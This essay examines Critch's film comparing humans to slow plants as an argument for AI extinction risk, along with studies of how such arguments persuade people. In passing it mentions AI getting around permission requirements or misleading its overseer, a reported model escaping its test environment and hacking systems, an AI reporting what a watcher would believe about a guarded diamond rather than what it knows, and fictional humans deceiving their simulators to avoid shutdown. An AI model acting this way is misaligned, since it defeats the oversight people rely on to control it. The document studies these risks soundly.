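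For irreversible actions, it is safer to make an AI system wait for permission than to rely on pausing it once harm has begun. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends limiting what AI systems can do without further authorisation, so that people need to examine only the decisions with the most serious consequences. Because nothing happens until somebody agrees, a faster AI has no advantage over a slower one in getting past the requirement by speed alone. It could still look for a way around the requirement or mislead the person who decides, and that person needs usable evidence, enough time and the authority to refuse. The requirement also causes delays that competitors have a reason to avoid, so it would probably last only if they all had to accept it.

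## The comparison with plants, and whether the video persuades or misleads

People need safeguards like these only if AI systems would otherwise harm them. Critch's fourth premise, which is based on the comparison with plants, is his reason to expect that harm.

### From slow to disposable

How people treat plants depends little on how slowly plants move. In California, loggers cut down most of the old coast redwoods, and other people later set up parks to protect many of those that remained, though all the trees were equally slow. People also swat flies, which react faster than people do. A tree's slowness matters only because it keeps the tree from escaping, and whether people cut the tree down or protect it depends on whether they want timber or a forest.

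Most people also think that plants, unlike humans, feel nothing, and this difference is unrelated to speed. An AI that waited 23 subjective days for a person to react could still know that it was dealing with a mind.

One commenter doubted that an AI would want people for their atoms. The commenter thought a superintelligence would care more about humans as the only beings that had ever created one, and that it could get fuel and carbon more easily elsewhere. A person contains about 11 kilograms of carbon, so all eight billion people contain about 0.09 billion tonnes. The world's plants contain roughly 450 billion tonnes, about 5,000 times as much.

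But people could die without anyone wanting their carbon. Engineers who flood a valley to make a reservoir kill the ants there without having anything against them. Humans need farmland, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, and an AI economy that covered the land with power stations or overheated the planet would destroy these as a side effect. The commenter partly anticipated this, suggesting that an AI might see little difference between a person and the concrete wall next to them. An AI that was interested in its makers wouldn't necessarily protect many of them either, since it could study humanity from human records and a few thousand survivors.

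Indifference is harmless, though, if AI systems take little land and energy, so the argument needs a reason to expect them to keep taking more. The usual reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that an advanced AI will tend to pursue sub-goals such as staying in operation and gaining resources, because they help with almost any final goal. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21 percent had heard of the term. The experts fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Critch's comparison makes sense only to someone who leans towards the second view, and a slow-motion video gives no reason to lean that way.

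### Gorillas, ants and drifting goals

In the comment thread, someone who appears to be Critch compared the speed argument with the more familiar argument that we shouldn't expect AI to respect humans when humans don't much respect gorillas or ants. The commenter called that argument "okay" but objected that it relies on many unstated assumptions about how an AI's mind is built, whereas a speed advantage should exist in most possible futures.

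This is a fair defence of the first premise, at least for a modest speed ratio. But the post's comparison includes wildlife and insects as well as plants. Gorillas are wildlife and ants are insects, so moving from "humans are slow" to "humans are disposable" brings back the assumptions that the reply was meant to avoid. AI Impacts lists the argument about goals separately. According to that argument, people will build AI systems that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems capable enough to control the future.

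Speed could still affect goals by giving them more time to change. Suppose that a digital civilisation starts out friendly, and that in each subjective year it has a one-in-a-million chance of turning against humans for good. Over Critch's 10 million subjective years, the chance that it does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>10,000,000</sup> ≈ 99.995 percent

At a speed ratio of 100, one calendar year contains 100 subjective years, and the chance of drift is 0.01 percent. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and the real rate could be far lower, because software can copy its goals exactly and check the copies. Even so, the drift argument connects speed to danger more directly than the comparison with plants does, though it depends heavily on the disputed figure of 10 million.

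### What Critch's trials can show

When a commenter asked how people had responded, Critch said he had shown the film to about half of his roughly 30 listeners. All the listeners seemed more thoughtful after he made the comparison with plants. Those who saw the film also spent considerably more time coming up with their own ideas about how things could go wrong.

This was the effect he wanted, but he didn't say that he chose at random who saw the video, and he may have shown it to people who had more time or seemed more interested. He judged the reactions himself, knowing who had watched it and hoping it would work. Viewers also got a silent 30-second pause, which might produce more ideas whatever is on the screen.

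Critch reported no measure of belief, such as how likely each person thought extinction was before and after the conversation. Thinking of more disasters could raise that estimate without giving anyone a better reason for it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, describe the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A listener who has just invented five catastrophes will easily think of examples. Critch does ask listeners to imagine a year that turns out fine, but everything he then adds makes such a year harder to imagine.

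### Which arguments change minds

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on the video. The closest evidence is an informal 2024 poll by Katja Grace and a colleague, who gave about 500 Americans one written argument each, mostly from the AI Impacts list. Before and after reading it, participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment.

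The speed argument was among the three that raised estimates the most. It did better than the "second species" argument, which resembles the comparison with gorillas. But the effects were small. Across all the arguments, 20 percent of people raised their estimate and 15 percent lowered it, and the average rose by only 1.3 percentage points, from about 24 percent. As a control, some participants read an argument that AI would contribute a great deal to music production. It was one of the worst at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling, so people can evidently find an argument compelling without becoming more worried about extinction.

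In an earlier round, Grace and her colleague printed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. Critch's listeners might react similarly if they heard about physical bottlenecks right after the video.

A longer event had a larger effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case for extinction risk, then spent 35 minutes in discussion with a moderator who raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the average estimate among 89 attendees rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 points, and their confidence also rose. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to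 attend, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. Still, the pattern fits Critch's expectation that a short introduction works on people who see no risk, though newcomers are also the least likely to notice what a speaker leaves out.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read a packet of articles about AI's dangers. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. The result was inconclusive for their views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to Critch's argument.

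Campaigners, by contrast, want to get people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. But the music argument also did well on this kind of question, so the results are weak evidence about which messages change beliefs.

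Real events may persuade people better than imagined ones. In July 2026 focus groups, warnings from the heads of AI companies did not convince conservatives that catastrophic risks were plausible. The research firm Engagious then replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). New groups in August no longer dismissed the risks as fearmongering. The firm had also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not fully explain the difference. Critch had no comparable incident to cite in 2022.

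Video may not be especially persuasive either. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), an experiment on international relations, compared an AI-generated video with written versions of the same scenario. The video shifted policy preferences no more than long text alone did, and slightly less than text with pictures. This was a hard test for video, though, because people can easily imagine the scenario from a description, whereas Critch uses his film to show something they can't.

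### How a proper test might work

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a good model in *The As-If Machine*. They built an AI system that helps people write a story about how their own lives would change if a policy risk came true. One control group read an expert-written story on the same subject, and another used the system to write about something unrelated. The researchers ran the experiment twice, once on cuts to science funding with 1,007 people and once on cyberattacks against satellites with 894. They measured separately how close the risk felt and what people wanted done about it.

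Writing made the risk feel closer than the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average. Support for action rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. In the science experiment, the comparison with unrelated writing showed no significant effect on support. A vivid picture can therefore make a risk feel closer without much change in what people think should be done.

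Researchers could test Critch's film by randomly assigning people to watch the slowed platform, the same platform at normal speed, or a blank screen for 30 seconds, and then giving everyone the same argument. They would need about 120 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. With 15 people in each group, as in Critch's trials, they could reliably detect only an effect of about one standard deviation. They should ask participants for probabilities before, immediately after and some weeks later. They should also include questions with known answers, such as whether a drone flying at top speed would cross a city any sooner if its controller thought 100 times faster.

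### Whether the picture leads to accurate beliefs

The drone question matters because one reader, commenting on the film, accepted that it might persuade people but asked whether it moved them towards an accurate view of the risk. The reader worried that it would encourage thinking "unmoored" from the speed of physical processes and from how hard it is even for a very intelligent system to predict a complicated world. The reader thought the film would help if it took people from "no way" to thinking that the matter deserved more research, but would be neutral at best if it made them forget about physical limits. The reader suggested describing at least one concrete attack that an AI could carry out because of its speed and that humans couldn't.

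A commenter who is apparently Critch replied that the film and argument move people who see no risk or don't understand the concern in an accurate direction more reliably than most short arguments do. Another commenter agreed that physical bottlenecks probably exist, but pointed out that nobody will study their size without first taking fast AI seriously.

A listener who moves in the right direction can still overshoot. If the true probability of extinction were 10 percent, someone who moved from 0 to 15 percent would end up closer to the truth, but someone who moved from 0 to 60 percent would end up much further from it. The small shifts in Grace's poll suggest that most people wouldn't go that far after one short argument. But nobody knows the true probability, so researchers would do better to check whether listeners make the specific mistake the reader feared. A speaker could also guard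 against that mistake with one sentence after the film, saying that the trains would look just as slow to the AI as the people do.

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about existential risk made individual participants more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about present harms.

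Another commenter objected that the film suggests AI will be like a human, only faster. An AI might divide the world into categories quite different from a human's, and the commenter preferred examples that show this. One was the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI to report what it actually knows, which can arise even if the AI is no faster than a person. Suppose that people train an AI to guard a diamond and to answer questions about whether it is still there. The AI could learn to report what it knows about the diamond, or it could learn to say what a person watching the camera would believe. Both habits would earn full marks in training, but they would lead to different answers if a thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens.

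The objection is good because viewers of the film see the scene from the camera's point of view. They imagine the boredom of waiting years for an answer, but a program can stop running until the answer arrives. They also recognise the commuters as people, which weakens the comparison with rocks.

How much this misleads anyone is less certain. In their main experiment, Hou and colleagues compared descriptions of AI with and without humanising language, and found little or no immediate difference in readers' opinions. But they tested wording, and a film that puts the viewer in the AI's place might have a stronger effect.

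### Three other pictures

Other stories about unequal minds change different details:

| Picture | Advantage of the stronger side | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Critch's film and commentary | Speed | Indifference |
| Humans and apes | Intelligence | Its own needs |
| "That Alien Message" | Speed and intelligence | Fear of being switched off |
| "The New Accelerator" | Speed | Curiosity and mischief |

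One commenter imagined apes debating whether to create humans. The apes worry that humans will reach the bananas at the top of the tree, or lure leopards to the colony and hide. They don't foresee a world in which apes survive only in captivity or by human permission. Humans don't need faster reflexes for any of this, so the comparison supports the concern that people could lose control of AI, and it doesn't depend on a speed ratio. But developers have at least some influence over the goals of their AI systems, which apes never had over humans.

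Eliezer Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message" (2008) puts the reader on the fast side. Humanity discovers that it lives in a simulation run by slow, rather dim aliens, and secretly plans its escape. In a later video adaptation, a million human years pass in about three alien hours, a speed ratio of roughly three billion. The humans don't have to hate the aliens to deceive them, because they know the aliens could switch them off. The adaptation also has the humans wait three alien days for some proteins, or about 24 million years at that ratio, so physical processes still slow them down. A critic on another forum objected that these humans have a whole universe to compute and experiment in, whereas an AI has only the hardware it can get. The critic added that real AI systems would come after many weaker ones, whose failures could serve as warnings.

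In "The New Accelerator" (1901), H. G. Wells imagined people who become faster without becoming more intelligent or hostile. A professor and the narrator take a drug that speeds them up several thousand times, then stroll among holidaymakers who look like waxworks. They find the crowd comic but don't want to harm it, and the worst they do is throw a neighbour's irritating lapdog. Wells also included a physical limit on their speed. A walker at 2,000 times normal speed would move at about 2.8 kilometres a second, and friction with the air begins to scorch the men's clothes. The narrator admits that people might abuse the drug, but the two men decide to sell it anyway.
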